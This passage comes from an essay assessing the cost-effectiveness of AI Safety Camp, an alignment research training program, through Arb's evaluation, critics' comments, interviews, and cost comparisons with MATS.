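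The rate of 7.9% is uncertain because it rests on eight people. A true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15% would be consistent with that result. The method also doesn't count some benefits, such as those for people who would have entered the field a year later without the camp, or who took a job in the field without publishing. A commenter from MATS thought it was a mistake to leave out the training that research leads get from running a project, because he believed the field was especially short of people who can lead projects.

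Satisfied alumni may well have been more likely to answer the survey, but that couldn't have raised the 7.9% figure, because Arb looked up careers without relying on replies.

### Earlier camps and the present format

The career data came only from online editions, so the in-person camps did not affect the main estimate. That was a sensible choice, because one alumnus, who valued the camp mostly for the encouragement it gave him, imagined that the encouragement worked twenty times better in person.

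But online editions have also changed. The fourth ran for only ten days, the sixth had established mentors, and none of the three had research leads.

The camp has also grown. The eight new researchers came from three editions, an average of fewer than three per edition, while the cost estimate assumes a camp of 100 people would produce five to ten. If the added places go to people less likely to stay in the field, a smaller share of participants will become researchers. One of the assessment's authors suggested repeating the analysis on the eighth edition, which was larger and used a single format.

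### What a new researcher is worth

Arb did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research. A commenter on Holton and Yagudin's assessment asked how the camp compared with other programs in a cost-effectiveness model from the Center for AI Safety. That model counts years of research, adjusted for quality and for how soon they happen.

One author assumed that producing a new researcher costs $30,000 and that each does ten years of research, which gives 333 research years per $1 million. The commenter replied that the model discounts future work by 20% a year, so even an endless career counts as only five years. The model also values a research engineer at a tenth of a research scientist. The author then cut the ten years to 4.5 and counted only half of the new researchers, which lowered the result to about 75. A three-year delay before they started work would halve that figure. Together,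 these changes would reduce the estimated value for money by almost nine-tenths without changing the cost of producing a researcher.

The camp's value also depends on whether the field is short of researchers or of money to pay them. Holton and Yagudin compared paying $80,000 to fund an existing researcher for a year with paying about $40,000 to create a new one. If a university or company then hires the new researcher, the donor gets the later work at no extra cost. If the researcher applies to the same donor for a grant, the donor has to pay again or turn down someone else. Holton guessed that new researchers were the better use of money, but the camp's organisers have since written that the field lacks money for salaries more than it lacks trainees. If they are right, the estimate overstates what a donor gets from each new researcher.

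### Kwa's criticisms

Thomas Kwa made the most complete public case against the camp in the comments on Ellen and Linsefors's appeal. He estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had some good reason for turning it down.

He argued that the camp no longer attracted the best people. MATS had improved steadily and become more prestigious, the Astra fellowship had appeared, and some people went straight to residencies at OpenAI or Anthropic. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but said this was by design. She wrote that after MATS takes the top mentors and applicants, there are still dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring. Some of the camp's participants later get into MATS, which she took as proof that MATS's selection misses people at first. Others can't take three months off work.

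Linsefors also claimed that anyone who thought only programs like MATS were worth running had to believe that those programs never reject a person worth accepting. That is an overstatement, because a sceptical donor only has to think that the next dollar would do more good at MATS. But she does show that the camp can be useful without competing for the same people. Peter Barnett, the 2021 participant who worried about some of Ellen's projects, thought the camp's low cost justified it even for someone who was 80% confident that only top talent matters.

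Kwa also found that only two of the papers listed in the camp's Manifund appeal dated from 2022 or later, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers in total, so the rate had hardly fallen. That is true of the yearly rate, but the number of papers per participant did fall. The first five editions had 121 participants in total, as did the next three, and six of the eight papers date from the earlier period. These numbers are too small to prove a decline, and teams from the eighth edition had had only about half a year to publish.

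The organisers' main answer was that they don't aim for papers. Ellen pointed to about 50 research outputs, including forum posts, and Linsefors wrote that most of the value came from what participants learned. Kwa later read one camp post on a subject he knew and thought it slightly weaker than a post of his own that had taken nine weeks of full-time work. He estimated that the camp team had spent 24 such weeks. A team member put it at 12 to 15 and said the team had been beginners who spent much of that time learning. If this team was typical, the research alone would not justify the camp, though the training still might.

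Kwa's third complaint was that the camp had commissioned its own evaluation. The organisers paid Arb $10,000 from separate funding. Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp, and Yagudin was one of the report's two authors. Both directors and both organisers were invited to comment before publication. Ellen replied that Holton, the main evaluator, had no connection with the camp and that Leech had deliberately stood back, but still advised readers to take the report "with a grain of salt".

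Linsefors argued that Arb had little reason to please the camp because the organisers were unlikely to hire it again. Another commenter thought this helped only a little, because people feel indebted to whoever pays them, even once, and an evaluator also has future clients to think about. That seems generally right to me, but Arb's report contains more criticism of its own figures than an advertisement would.

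The survey is the weakest part of Arb's evaluation. Its example of a typical researcher who owes their start to the camp is Leech, one of Arb's own directors. The 7.9% figure doesn't depend on the survey.

Finally, Kwa argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so counting new researchers measures the wrong thing. He would have added up the research that recent alumni went on to do, but didn't have time. Linsefors accepted that this was important. She said the camp had some very successful alumni, but was less sure how many of them would have succeeded without it. She had asked Arb to interview these alumni for a second report.

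This is a more serious problem for the estimate than the source of Arb's fee. If one of the eight new researchers does most of the useful work, the camp's value depends largely on whether that person needed the camp, which an average cost for all eight doesn't measure. Arb considered Bushnaq the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and he thought he might never have entered the field without it. His account is better evidence on this point than the conversion rate, though he attended the edition with established mentors.

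### Steiner's interviews

Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022. The camp had not commissioned him. He had asked to speak to the organisers too, but Ellen misunderstood the request. She was later glad of this, because talking to the organisers might have influenced what he wrote.

In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Steiner estimated how much each of the camp's functions contributed to its value. He attributed 35% to letting people test whether the work suited them, 30% to helping them show their skills to employers, and 15% to the research itself, down from the 25% he gave research before the interviews. Ellen said the revised estimates matched his impression of the first five editions.

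Participants were generally positive about the camp, but most got little from their mentors, who rarely had time to do more than offer occasional advice and read the final report. Participants also tended to think they would prefer working online, although they had not tried both formats. This suggests that senior mentors and a shared venue added less than their cost might imply, which supports two of the camp's main savings.

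Steiner's findings also complicate Arb's estimate. He considered it a success when someone learned that alignment research was not for them, but Arb's method does not count this as a benefit. On the other hand, he found that the camp was full of people who had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment. Such people are more likely to have entered the field anyway. He noted that it was hard to separate the camp's effect from the path they were already on.

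Linsefors also cited a survey of resources for learning about alignment, in which the camp had the highest average score for usefulness, 3.4 out of 4. Based on the published totals, at most about 25 people rated the camp, and people who had left the field were unlikely to see the survey. The survey is good evidence that the camp was popular with those who stayed in the field.

### The comparison with MATS

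Marius Hobbhahn, who attended both programs, commented on the January 2024 appeal that the camp was probably about 50 times cheaper than MATS. He thought MATS had more impact, but that the camp was clearly worth continuing because it cost so much less. Another commenter multiplied Arb's figure for the camp's cost per researcher by 50 and got $600,000 to $1.5 million, which seemed far too much for MATS. One of the organisers replied that Hobbhahn probably meant the cost per participant, and guessed that MATS spent about $50,000 on each.

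When raising money for 2026, MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. In its summer program that year, MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing. Without the stipend, an additional fellow would cost about $25,800.

| Version of the camp | Cost per person with stipends | MATS costs | Cost per person without stipends | MATS costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
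| Tenth edition, as run | $1,000 | 40 times as much | $600 | 43 times as much |
| Tenth edition, normal budget | $1,900 | 22 times as much | $780 | 33 times as much |

Hobbhahn's guess was therefore a little high, but reasonable. The result depends somewhat on the assumed stipend. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives $19,200 for twelve weeks, which would lower the 43 to about 36. The table also compares the cost of one more MATS fellow with the average cost of a camp participant. In the plans for the eleventh edition, one more participant cost about $280 to $500 without stipends, which would make MATS 50 to 90 times as expensive.

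The gap may be growing. For early 2027, MATS offers fellows in technical subjects up to $16,000 a month for computing. A fellow who used all of it would spend more than $40,000 on computing alone.

Much of the difference comes from how long people work. A MATS fellow works full-time for twelve weeks, or about 480 hours, while a camp participant works about 140. MATS still costs about twelve times as much per hour as the camp's tenth edition did.

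The difference shrinks further when the programs are compared by results. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, which at its current cost comes to $51,000 for each alum working in the field. If Arb's 7.9% held for the tenth edition's team members, the camp would have spent about $15,000 per new researcher, less than a third as much. This comparison is still unfair to both programs. MATS's 80% includes people who would have worked in the field anyway, whom Arb tried to exclude. But MATS mainly aims to make promising researchers better and faster, which Arb's method doesn't measure.

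The two programs also share some successes. MATS quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he runs, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The camp's organisers count two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni. Both programs may have been necessary, but a donor who gives each of them full credit for Apollo is counting it twice.
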